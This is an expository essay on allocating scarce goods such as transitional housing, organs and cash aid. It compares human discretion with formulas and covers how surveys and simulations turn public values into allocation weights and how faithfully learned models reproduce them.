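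Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, tested this on homelessness caseworkers, whom researchers have since compared with language models. They used records of 12,715 households that sought help in St Louis, Missouri, between 2007 and 2014, when no formula decided who got which service. They focused on emergency shelter and on transitional housing, which is more intensive and usually does more to keep people from becoming homeless again.

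They first looked for routines by fitting decision trees to the records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and they allowed at most four in a row. The tree for transitional housing mostly picked out households headed by men with a monthly income of $666.50 or less who had called the homelessness hotline before or were under 23, and households headed by women under 19. Given one household that had received transitional housing and one that had not, the tree ranked the recipient higher about 87% of the time. The figure for emergency shelter was 76%. A more complicated model that could combine many more facts reached about 94% for both.

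So short rules explained much of what the caseworkers did, and most of the rest also followed a pattern. Pokharel and colleagues find this reassuring because it means that the caseworkers were not deciding arbitrarily, but consistent decisions can still be unfair. The short rules favoured men for the better service. The researchers suggest that more of the men may have had addictions, disabilities or mental illness, which could justify the difference, but predictability can't show whether the caseworkers had a good reason or were prejudiced.

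They then examined the decisions the short trees got wrong, nearly a quarter of the total, and treated them as cases where caseworkers had used discretion. In 688 cases the trees predicted a shelter but the household got transitional housing, and in 749 cases the reverse happened. Both groups were less vulnerable than other households for which the trees had made the same prediction. Caseworkers seem to have followed the routine for the most vulnerable households and made exceptions among the others.

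The exceptions appear to have done some good. For each household, the researchers used a model to estimate how much transitional housing would lower its chance of returning to homelessness, compared with a shelter. The caseworkers had never seen such estimates. Yet the households they moved up to transitional housing stood to gain significantly more than a random selection would have, and those they moved down to a shelter stood to lose no more than a random selection would have.

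This is the best evidence here that human discretion can work, but it has weaknesses. A household may have gone to a shelter because every transitional home was full that night, rather than because of a caseworker's judgment about the household. The estimates of benefit also come from records of the caseworkers' decisions. If they gave transitional housing to people who seemed determined to find work, and nobody wrote that down, the estimated benefit of the housing would include some of the effect of that determination.

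Even if the estimates are right, whether the caseworkers chose well depends on which ethical principle is used to judge them. Under federal guidelines, they were often supposed to help the most vulnerable first, while their agencies' funding depended on how many people stayed out of homelessness. In the exceptional cases, they gave the better service to less vulnerable people who would gain more from it. A utilitarian would approve, while a prioritarian's judgment would depend on how much more those people gained.

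### Skipping the organ list

Unlike the caseworkers in St Louis, American organ procurement organisations have a ranking to follow for every organ, but they increasingly ignore it. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), found that they skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from dead donors in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier.

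One of the people they skipped was Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had been on the list for nearly a decade. His immune system would reject almost any kidney, but in 2024 a perfect match became available, and he was first in line after a planned operation on another patient did not go ahead. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, and kidneys can last up to 48. The procurement organisation let the hospital that already had the kidney choose one of its own patients. The hospital gave it to a man 3,557 places further down the list, who had waited less than six months.

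OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines out-of-sequence allocation as offering or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the match run and breaks the network's policy. This usually happens through an "open offer", in which a procurement organisation picks a hospital and the hospital picks the patient. It is different from a doctor declining an organ for the patient at the top of the list, which the rules allow.

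Procurement organisations say they make open offers to save organs. Doctors often refuse an organ many times while it deteriorates, and an open offer to a willing hospital can prevent waste. The organisations were also under pressure from regulators, who from 2020 moved to grade them on how many organs they placed and planned to start dismissing the worst performers in 2026. Transplants reached a record in 2024. But open offers also save staff time, and some organisations began to use them long before an organ was in danger. One in St Louis required an open offer once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight hours and later to six.

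The Times found that 37% of the kidneys allocated outside the normal process in 2024 were of above-average quality, so the organisations were not just placing organs that nobody wanted. The organs did not go to the sickest patients either. About 80% of donated hearts normally go to people ill enough to be in hospital, but the figure was below 40% when staff skipped the list. White people made up 39% of those waiting but received 46% of all transplants and 50% of those in which somebody had been skipped.

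Comparing all transplants this way could mislead if the skipped lists involved unusual organs. A study that one of its researchers discussed with HCPLive (2026) addresses this problem by comparing two kidneys from the same donor, when one went to a patient in the proper order and the other did not. Patients who received kidneys out of order tended to have more education, and were more likely to have private insurance and to get a transplant before ever needing dialysis.

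The network says that the proportion of donated organs nobody uses has risen along with the practice of skipping patients, which counts against the defence that skipping saves organs. It doesn't refute that defence, because procurement organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, and more of those would have gone to waste anyway. The organisations' records do little to settle the question. Employees told the Times that some organisations logged an open offer only if it succeeded, and that some staff always gave "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients, even when it was false.

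Oversight was weak for years. The network's review committee, made up largely of transplant doctors and procurement officials, closed more than 99.5% of these cases without action. On 21 February 2025 the US health secretary directed the network to clarify its policies and propose a plan to make its members comply, according to the network's response (OPTN, 2025). The health department also rejected the procurement organisations' main legal defence. It said the rule against wasting organs lets transplant centres redirect an organ that would otherwise be lost, but does not let procurement organisations make offers out of order.

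That August the network told its members how to comply, and the donation group The Alliance relayed the announcement in *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025). On 27 August the health department launched a dashboard to track skipped patients, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. The network also planned to audit staff who recorded "other" as the reason for passing someone over. These measures make skipping more visible, but they don't remove the pressures behind it. A procurement organisation that risks losing its contract for placing too few organs still has a reason to call the surgeon most likely to accept.

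### Villagers and a poverty score

In Indonesia, economists directly compared human judgment with a formula by randomly assigning similar groups to each, which nobody did in St Louis or the organ system. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, describes the experiment, which covered 640 villages and urban neighbourhoods where the government was about to give poor households a small cash payment. The economists randomly assigned each place to one of three methods for identifying those households.

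In some villages, officials recorded facts such as what a house was made of and whether the family owned a motorbike, then used a formula to predict how much the household spent. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In a third group, residents ranked the households, then officials used the formula to check those ranked poorest.

The researchers had separately surveyed household spending, and they counted a household as poor if it spent less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. By this standard, the formula wrongly included or excluded about 30% of households, compared with about 33% for the residents' ranking and for the hybrid. Most of the difference came from households close to the poverty line, and it was too small to change a typical programme's effect on poverty by much.

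To test whether village leaders favored their own families, the researchers invited only leaders to some meetings and everyone to others. They found no sign of such favoritism. Residents ranked the households in random order, and their accuracy fell as the meeting went on, seemingly because they got tired.

The main explanation was that residents meant something different by poverty. They considered how well a family could earn a living, so they might rank a widow's household as poorer than another that spent the same amount. Their rankings matched how households rated their own poverty better than the formula's did. Residents were also much more satisfied with the result, and villages that made their own rankings had about 60% fewer complaints than villages that used the formula.

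Which method was more accurate depends on how poverty is defined. The formula was slightly better at predicting spending, which is what its designers had built it to do, while the residents were better at identifying the households that their neighbours recognised as poor. Satisfaction with a ranking does not prove that it is just, because a majority may be happy with one that leaves out an unpopular minority, and the few people it harms may not dare to complain.

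### Should people be free to depart from a rule?

The usual argument for discretion is that no form records everything that matters. Pokharel and colleagues cite research on child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used what they knew about particular families to make up for the limits of a computer's risk score. The Indonesian villagers also knew things about their neighbours that a list of possessions would not show.

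One reply is to improve the form. The UK appeals panel has repeatedly approved patients with certain conditions, such as acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. The NHS could add these conditions to the standard criteria so that the patients no longer need to appeal. This works for facts that come up often, but nobody can list every rare one in advance. People may also treat an impression as a fact, as the Seattle surgeon did with the businessman's church work.

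Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a person also has to know when to use it. Suppose a rule makes the right yes-or-no decision in 80 cases out of 100, and a caseworker reverses 20 of its decisions. If she chose those 20 at random, she would on average correct four mistakes and create 16 new ones, leaving 68 right decisions. She avoids making the results worse only if at least half of her reversals correct mistakes, although only a fifth of the rule's decisions are mistakes. She might manage this if she knows her clients well, but probably not if she reverses the rule whenever she feels sympathy.

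Some people also value discretion because they think a person whose life is at stake deserves individual attention. Laura Field told the Times that her husband Corey "was not just a number in a database". But the ranking had placed him tenth for a liver, and people skipped him. He died two months later. The Seattle committee didn't give patients much individual attention either. One member, a housewife, wished she could meet them, while another, a surgeon, was glad to know them only as numbers.

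Attention to one person can also come at the expense of others whom nobody sees. In 1964 the Seattle rules excluded a 16-year-old girl because of her age. Albert Babb, an engineering professor and friend of her father, led a team that built a portable dialysis machine in three months so that she could be treated at home. Their work led to cheaper home dialysis for many other patients, and it would be perverse to regret it. But a girl whose father had no such friend would have died. Defenders of discretion can answer that an institution should at least give people a hearing and an explanation when it refuses them, but it could owe them both even if it used a formula to rank them.

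The most common complaint against discretion is that two people with the same needs may get different answers from different officials. The St Louis caseworkers were more predictable than this suggests, and a panel that votes on each case can cancel out some of its members' quirks. But when a rule is wrong, applying it consistently repeats the mistake. The UK liver score contained the same error about cancer patients for years, and it affected every centre in the country. Separate officials make different mistakes, so comparing their decisions may expose the bad ones, but in most institutions nobody compares them.

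Favouritism is harder to excuse. Lifebanc, an organ procurement organisation in northeast Ohio, allocated more than a third of its kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs out of order. It sent more of these out-of-order organs to the Cleveland Clinic than to all other hospitals combined, after hiring senior leaders who had worked there. Lifebanc said it made offers to hospitals likely to accept them, and the clinic said it did not control allocation. But another hospital nearby accepted organs at a higher rate than the clinic.

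A defender of discretion can reply that people who write rules have favourites too, and that the Indonesian villagers had plenty of freedom but showed no sign of this problem. The villagers ranked their neighbours in a meeting, whereas procurement staff could phone a surgeon without recording the call. The UK appeals panel stops a centre from voting on its own patient. These safeguards make it harder for an official to help a friend in secret, and an institution can adopt them without giving up discretion. They help much less against a prejudice that everyone in the room shares. A public meeting may stop a village head from favouring his cousin, but a family that the whole village dislikes would probably do better under a formula based only on what its walls are made of and whether it owns a motorbike.

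## How can people's values be put into an allocation system?

The Indonesian officials could have built a formula around the villagers' own idea of poverty, but someone would first have had to find out what that idea was and express it in numbers.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes three ways to put moral values into a computer. Designers can work from the top down, choosing general principles and programming them in. They can work from the bottom up, collecting people's verdicts on particular cases and having a computer find the pattern. Or they can combine the two, asking people which facts about a patient should count and then learning from their choices how much each one counts.

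Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer to combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. A top-down approach requires picking principles that other people reject, and words like "justice" are too vague for a computer to apply. A purely bottom-up system needs an enormous amount of data. They imagine perhaps 1,000 people who each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and judge 100 written by others. Without a list of relevant facts, the computer would have to check whether even the choice between "a" and "the" helps to predict the verdicts. Even if it learned to predict them well, it couldn't give a patient a reason for being refused.

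### Writing the values in

The US transplant network took a top-down approach. In December 2018 its board approved the idea of "continuous distribution", according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores. The older rules sorted candidates into groups and went through one group before starting the next. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues give the example of an organ from a child. It might go first to children within a fixed distance of the donor hospital, then to very sick adults within the same distance, and then to children farther away. A child just outside that distance came after all those adults.

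Continuous distribution removes the boundaries and gives every candidate a composite score. A committee chooses the attributes that count, draws up a scale that rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and sets the weights. The score for lungs is:

score = 25% × urgency + 25% × expected survival after transplant + 20% × being a child + 15% × being hard to match + 10% × ease of placement + 5% × having been a living donor

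"Hard to match" covers blood type, height and an immune system that would reject many organs. Ease of placement depends mostly on how far the lungs have to travel. Take two adults who have never donated an organ, with invented ratings:

| | Weight | Nearby patient | Distant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hard to match | 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
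| Ease of placement | 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | **0.37** | **0.40** |

The distant patient gets the lungs. If the committee doubled the weight for placement to 20% and cut urgency and survival to 20% each, the nearby patient would get them instead, with a score of 0.41 to the distant patient's 0.35.

Half of the total weight is split equally between urgency and survival. A patient gains points for being expected to live longer with the lungs and to die sooner without them, so this half of the score resembles the UK's ranking by benefit. The two would match exactly only if the committee measured urgency and survival in the same units on linear scales. Choosing the scales also involves value judgments. If a committee rated a patient with one month to live at 1 and a patient with six months at 0.9, urgency would hardly separate them, whatever its weight.

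### How a committee finds its weights

The network invites anyone to help decide how much each attribute should count. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more if everything else is equal. A method called the analytic hierarchy process turns the answers into weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the network's description of the exercise.

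People's answers about which factors matter more are hard to interpret. Someone who says that blood type matters more than distance probably doesn't know how many people would live or die as a result. Papalexopoulos and colleagues call this "mixing apples & oranges". A committee could instead start from the weights implicit in its old rule. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) analysed past rankings of lung candidates to see whether a points score could approximate them. Starting this way would be familiar to a committee, but it would also carry over whatever was wrong with the old rule.

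Committees usually test their ideas by re-allocating past organs in a simulation, as the UK's statisticians did with livers. This used to be slow. On 29 April 2022, the group working on kidneys and pancreases asked for simulations of four sets of weights to compare with current policy, and Weaver, Miller and colleagues (2022) delivered the results on 20 October. At that speed, a committee can try only a handful of ideas and may never test the best weights.

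For lungs, Papalexopoulos and colleagues asked committee members which results they wanted, rather than what percentage distance deserved, and had a computer look for weights that would produce those results. They generated 10,000 random sets of weights and ran each one 20 times through a simulator with 3,326 lungs and 6,546 candidates from 2009 to 2011. They then trained simple models to predict 47 results, such as deaths and distance travelled, from the weights. With these models, a computer could find in seconds the weights that would minimise deaths without lungs travelling more than a given distance or outcomes becoming more unequal between blood types.

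As the weight on placement fell, lungs travelled farther and fewer people died waiting. Once the weight reached about 10% and the median journey about 175 nautical miles, longer journeys saved few additional lives. The committee chose 10%. It chose 20% for children after the researchers found that children needed a weight of at least 15–20% to keep their access to lungs high.

The point where the curve flattens is an empirical fact about lungs and aeroplanes, but it doesn't follow that the committee should have stopped there. A member who thought that saving one life justified almost any number of flights would have kept going. The curve shows the trade-off in each choice, but the members still have to decide which trade-off to accept.

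The researchers projected that the new policy would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, a fall of about 20%. The national transplant registry's own simulations projected 87 fewer deaths, a fall of 40%. Both forecasts predict fewer deaths, but the gap between them shows how uncertain such simulations are. The registry also expected transplant rates to rise for children and fall for people aged 65 or over. Older patients might not have guessed this from the list of weights, which doesn't mention them.

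Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics-by-design*, present this approach as a general way to combine ethical theory, data and the views of the people affected. They designed the tool so that people without technical training could explore the trade-offs and base their value judgments on evidence. This seems better than a survey that asks for weights in the abstract, since many people won't know how much distance should matter until they see how many lives would be lost by giving it weight. But whoever decides which results the tool displays has a good deal of influence. The lung researchers tracked transplant rates by race, sex, height and blood type, and a committee that could not see the rates for one of these would have had no reason to guard against disparities in it.

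Faster computing has since made it possible to search many more policies. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using the same underlying model. At that speed, 50,000 simulated years run one after another take about nine days instead of about 34 years. They simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could study the results. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, built a faster simulator for lungs, with separate modules for the main decision rules so that users can swap one rule for another. Pivo and colleagues highlighted four kidney policies that balance the goals differently, but faster simulation cannot settle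 which of them to adopt.

The network has moved much more slowly than computing has advanced. Its lung score took effect on 9 March 2023. The kidney policy was still being designed when Pivo and colleagues published in September 2025, and the network had also begun to redesign its rules for pancreases and livers. In 2026 the network was still considering continuous distribution for hearts. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* lists much the same considerations as the lung score (urgency, outcome after transplant, biology, access and efficiency), so the argument over kidneys is mainly about how much each should count.

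### Learning the values from choices

In a study at Duke University and the University of Maryland, volunteers chose between imaginary kidney patients without seeing a list of weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2020) inferred the weights from these choices in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They call their method a hybrid, and much later work has followed it.

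The researchers were working on kidney exchange, in which a computer looks for incompatible patient-donor pairs that can swap donors. Sometimes it can arrange the same number of transplants in more than one way. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one of the two type B patients has to wait. Ordinary software picks between them arbitrarily, and the researchers wanted the choice to reflect public values instead.

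The researchers first had to decide which facts should count. They asked 100 people, recruited on the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four things that morally ought to count in a kidney policy and four that ought not to. Of the answers about what ought to count, 80 concerned age, 53 concerned health behaviour such as drinking, and 44 concerned general health. Dependents came fourth with 18, and the researchers kept only the top three. They acknowledge that using age as an example in the instructions probably raised its total.

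They gave each of the three attributes two levels. A patient was 30 or 70, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices. The participants picked the young, healthy light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

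The next step was to turn the choices into scores. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each patient i gets a score pᵢ, and:

chance that people choose i over j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In the researchers' example, 100 people judge each pair among three patients, a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. If a's score is set at 1, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. The model predicts 1 ÷ (1 + 0.57), or 64%, for a over b, 71% for a over c, and 59% for b over c. These predictions differ slightly from the actual choices because two adjustable scores have to fit three results.

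With the real data, the young, healthy light drinker had a score of 1. The same patient scored 0.236 with past cancer, and 0.103 as a heavy drinker without cancer. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people would choose the healthy light drinker over the patient with past cancer. Bradley-Terry scores measure how widely people agree, and Freedman and colleagues warn against reading them as degrees of importance. If everybody thought one patient very slightly more deserving, nearly everybody would choose that patient, and the scores would be far apart. So the healthy patient's score, though about four times as high, does not mean that their life is worth four times as much.

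They also fitted a version in which each attribute multiplies a patient's score by a fixed amount. The published figures for this version put the heavy drinker above the patient with past cancer, although the volunteers chose the reverse. This is probably a mistake in the table, because the figures multiply correctly only if some move to different rows. With that correction, being 70 cuts a patient's score to about 9% of what it would otherwise be, heavy drinking to 13%, and past skin cancer to 29%.

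Finally, the researchers put the scores into the matching program. The program first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange. Among the arrangements that reach this number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because no volunteer had compared, say, two patients of one type with three of another.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but with the scores, the most popular type of patient was nearly twice as likely to be matched as the least popular. The scores mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match anyway.

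The exact scores mattered very little. When the researchers replaced 1, 0.236 and 0.103 with 1, 0.999 and 0.998, and spaced the remaining scores just as closely, the matches were almost the same. The program needed only the volunteers' order of preference. This is reassuring for tie-breaking, since nobody has to defend the precise numbers, but the numbers would matter if a program used them to weigh one patient against two.

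The volunteers made fewer of the ethical choices than the method's name suggests. The researchers decided that making more transplants should always take priority over choosing the patients volunteers preferred, whatever the survey answers were. They also chose to use only three attributes. The survey included only two ages, 30 and 70, so an allocator can't learn from the data how to compare the 40-year-old B with the 50-year-old D. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend its weights for a real exchange, which they say should consult patients, donors, surgeons and others.

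### When people disagree

With a single set of scores, the majority's preference decides every tie. By the model's estimate, about 70% of people would choose a light drinker who has had cancer over a heavy drinker who hasn't. The program therefore always chooses the light drinker, just as it would if everyone agreed.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to represent the minority too. She used the same survey answers to estimate how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to value the patients who could receive the new donor's kidney. The weights represent the values of someone the survey might have reached, not those of the donor. The heavy drinker would then win some of the ties, because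 some draws would favour heavy drinkers without cancer.

To compare the methods, she ranked each recipient in the drawn order of preference, from 1 for the favourite type of patient to 8 for the least favoured. The median rank was 3.24 with varied weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 when the program ignored preferences. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. But the test favours varied weights, because the ranks come from the same random draw that the program used to make each match, so that method would be expected to do better.

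The result looks rather like Broome's weighted lottery, except that Freedman's program sets a patient's chance by how many people favour patients of that type, rather than by the strength of the patient's claim. If a fifth of the population disliked some group for a bad reason, the program would act on that dislike about a fifth of the time. A single set of scores would usually suppress a minority prejudice, but it would enforce a majority one every time.

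Voting is another way to handle disagreement. WeBuildAI, a system Min Kyung Lee and colleagues designed for distributing donated food, has stakeholders' own models vote, as in the variant Das describes. A vote and an average can give different answers. Suppose two people rate one food bank 6 and another 5, while a third rates them 1 and 10. The second food bank has the higher average, but the first wins the vote by two to one. Voting stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also ignores that the third person may have a much stronger reason than the other two.

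### Asking about results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues object that most of these surveys ask people about the means of allocation, such as choosing between two patients or between blood type and distance, when people may be poor judges of what results those means will produce. They would ask people only what results they want from the whole system, and let a computer find the policy that best achieves them. Their proposal is close to what Papalexopoulos and colleagues did with the lung committee, but it replaces the committee's discussion with a survey and a calculation.

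Participants compared pairs of imaginary heart transplant systems, each described by six results over a year. In one comparison, the second system gained 0.7 more years of life per heart and had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but it gave 55 fewer transplants to people from disadvantaged areas. Participants could choose either system or say that it was too close to call.

The computer picks each question based on the earlier answers. It assumes that a person's values are a weighted sum of the six results, and keeps track of every set of weights that fits the person's answers so far. Someone who chooses the second system above can't be putting nearly all their weight on transplants for disadvantaged areas, so the computer rules those weights out. It then asks a question that should rule out a large part of what remains. After at most 30 questions it switches, if necessary, to a slower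 method that is guaranteed to find the weights to a chosen accuracy, provided the answers are consistent. People needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40.

Researchers assume a weighted sum partly out of necessity. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's values can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best compromise, even between two people, can grow exponentially with the number of results. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that values simply add up. For instance, having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient had abused them.

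To check the assumption, the researchers asked everyone ten more questions. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding cases people had found too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in words, and the researchers gave these explanations to large language models, which don't have to assume a weighted sum. The best model predicted 79.2% of the thirteen people's answers, compared with 82.3% for the weights. The difference is about four answers in 130, so it shows only that the language models found nothing large that the weights had missed.

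The researchers then averaged everyone's weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to those averages. For past months, a computer can work out the best possible allocation because the donors and patients who came next are already on record. The network learns to imitate those decisions without data on later arrivals. The researchers trained it on records from January to March 2019, then used records from April to December to compare it with the current US policy and a simple rule that gives each heart to whoever has the largest predicted gain in years.

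| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Largest gain first | Trained on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
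| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible total | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The current policy achieved 66% of the score possible with perfect foresight, using the participants' weights, and the trained network achieved 95%. The network did better than the current policy on everything except distance.

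Very little of that improvement came from the survey. The simple rule, designed without consulting anyone, reached 92%. Any policy designed to gain years of life would have beaten the current one by a wide margin, because the current policy gained fewer than half as many years in the simulation. The survey made a modest correction, sending noticeably more hearts to people from disadvantaged areas and people who are hard to match, while reducing the gain by about a tenth of a year per heart. The second most important result, survival without a transplant, barely changed under any policy, so the participants' concern for it had almost no effect.

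The 26 participants were all members of academic communities, and they disagreed a good deal. The average weight on survival without a transplant was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some people cared about it far more than others. The results exclude people who gave up partway, after about eight questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues describe their policy as better aligned with "human values", but they measured the values of a small group of academics, in a simulation that relied on predicted years of life.

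Asking only about results also settles an ethical dispute before the survey begins. A utilitarian can accept judging a system by its totals, but someone who thinks, with Broome, that a particular patient has a claim to the heart cannot say so, because the questions do not describe individual patients. Surveys about pairs of patients have the reverse problem, since people can express what they think each patient deserves but do not see how many others will die as a result. An institution could ask both kinds of question and look for conflicts between the answers.

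### Whose values?

Lay people and professionals disagree about which allocation principles are fair. Pius Krütli and colleagues, in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked both groups to rate various principles. Lay people rated treating the sickest first and using waiting lists as the fairest, while general practitioners gave more weight to prognosis. Among the four patients who need one organ, lay people's values would favour C, who is about to die, or D, who has waited longest, while the doctors' values would favour B. Persad and colleagues leave both of the principles lay people preferred out of their system.

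Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give several reasons for listening to the public. The public pays for public hospitals, may notice concerns that experts overlook, and is less likely to support a system that ignores its views. Medical training also doesn't help with some of the questions. Freedman and colleagues point out that doctors have no special insight into how much it should matter that a patient has small children. But doctors do know the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission, and people choosing between patients ought to be told it.

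None of this shows that the public is right. Eline Bunnik's *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* discusses whether public preferences have any moral authority. A survey can show that most people would rank heavy drinkers lower, but a majority can be cruel or misinformed, and the people it ranks lower may not be in the sample. The best argument for using surveys is that reasonable people disagree about how strongly to favour the worst off, somebody has to pick a number, and the people who will live under the rule have more right to pick it than a programmer does. That argument applies only to choices between reasonable options, so it can't justify a preference that nobody should act on.

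Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct the public's answers before using them. They compare this to a claim by the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who thought that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give some participants more information than others and measure how their choices change. To see whether people get confused, researchers could describe patients by three facts or by nine. They could also leave out race and wealth, then check whether the model still treats Black and white patients differently because of a related fact, such as where they live. The result would be a prediction of what people would choose if they were informed, rational and unbiased, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call "artificial improved democracy". They would use it to advise a surgeon who has to choose a recipient at three in the morning,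 but leave the decision to the surgeon.

They insist that this holds people only to their own standards. In early surveys by their team, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so removing the influence of race corrects a mistake that people would recognise. Smoking and drinking are harder cases, because most participants thought that doing either before diagnosis should count. Correcting that preference would be easy to defend if they changed their minds after learning more about addiction, but otherwise it would stay in the system, even if it was vindictive. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also concede that it may be hard to tell confusion from a sensible response to context, and people often answer the same question differently on different days.

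Savulescu's proposal, collective reflective equilibrium, sets a stricter test. Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" for the process in which a person adjusts both their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. Savulescu applies this process to a whole society. Surveys collect people's judgments, and ethicists compare them with moral theories and principles. A widely shared preference counts as evidence and may be a reason to revise a principle, but ethicists can reject a preference that no defensible principle supports, even if the people who hold it are fully informed.

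This approach could remove a vindictive preference that artificial improved democracy would keep. But ethicists decide what to remove, and they disagree about many of the cases that matter most. Harris would discard a public preference for patients who would live longer, while a utilitarian would keep it and might instead discard the public's attachment to waiting lists. Two panels could therefore filter the same survey conscientiously and give the organ to different patients.

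## Does a learned system keep the values it was taught?

After an institution has decided whose values to use, it still has to find out whether the system it trains on them decides as those people would. Fidelity is the degree to which a learned system reproduces the ethical choices of the people it represents. It can mean at least four things:

- On familiar cases, the system makes the same choices as the people whose answers trained it.
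- On new cases, it makes the choices they would have made.
- It decides for the same reasons as they do.
- It produces results that they endorse on reflection, once they know the consequences.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Suppose Ruth always gives a kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life. If the younger patient gains more years in every pair she judges, a model that always picks the younger patient will reproduce all her answers. But it will also give a kidney to a 24-year-old who would gain 10 years when Ruth would have given it to a 40-year-old who would gain 25.

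A model that matches people's choices on new cases may not match their reasons. Ruth may rank heavy drinkers lower because they usually gain fewer years of life, and Sam because he blames them for their illness. A model that subtracts points for a history of heavy drinking could match both of them for years, until the applicant is a former heavy drinker who has recovered completely. The model and Sam would still mark that patient down, but Ruth would not.

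A model could copy Sam's reason and still produce results he rejects. If he reads about addiction and stops blaming drinkers, he will prefer a model without the penalty, even though it contradicts his survey answers. So the last standard can conflict with the others.

### How well do models match people's answers?

Researchers usually test a model on cases like the ones it learned from. They hide some of the survey answers, fit the model to the rest and count how many hidden answers it predicts. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues did this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), using comparisons between kidney patients that a group at Duke University had collected from 30 people in one study and 80 in another. Models fitted to one person at a time predicted 89–92% of the hidden answers, and models fitted to everyone together predicted 87–92%, compared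 with 50% for guessing.

These scores are high, but they show only the weakest kind of fidelity. The hidden cases came from the same survey, so they described patients by the same few facts. The inputs Sheraz and colleagues list also include the participant's city, the local time and how many seconds the participant took to answer. These may help predict an answer, but nobody would offer them as reasons for giving someone a kidney. The shared model may also have used them to identify participants, in which case its accuracy doesn't show that one rule fits everyone.

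### People who change their answers

A model can't match a person's choices perfectly if the person makes different choices about the same case on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens. They asked people to judge 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a different order. The researchers analysed the answers of the 19 people in one study and the 52 in another who completed at least half the questions.

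Three of the six pairs were easy by design, and people almost always gave the same answers to these. In one of the three harder pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant, had waited five years and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. The patients also differed in how many hours they could work after the transplant. In the larger study, participants departed from their usual answer to the hard pairs 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

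This seems to have happened because people found the decisions hard, not because they were careless. They took longer when they gave an unusual answer, about 11 to 14 seconds on average compared with 9 or 10. They were also less consistent when the two patients scored similarly on the weights that the researchers had estimated for each participant.

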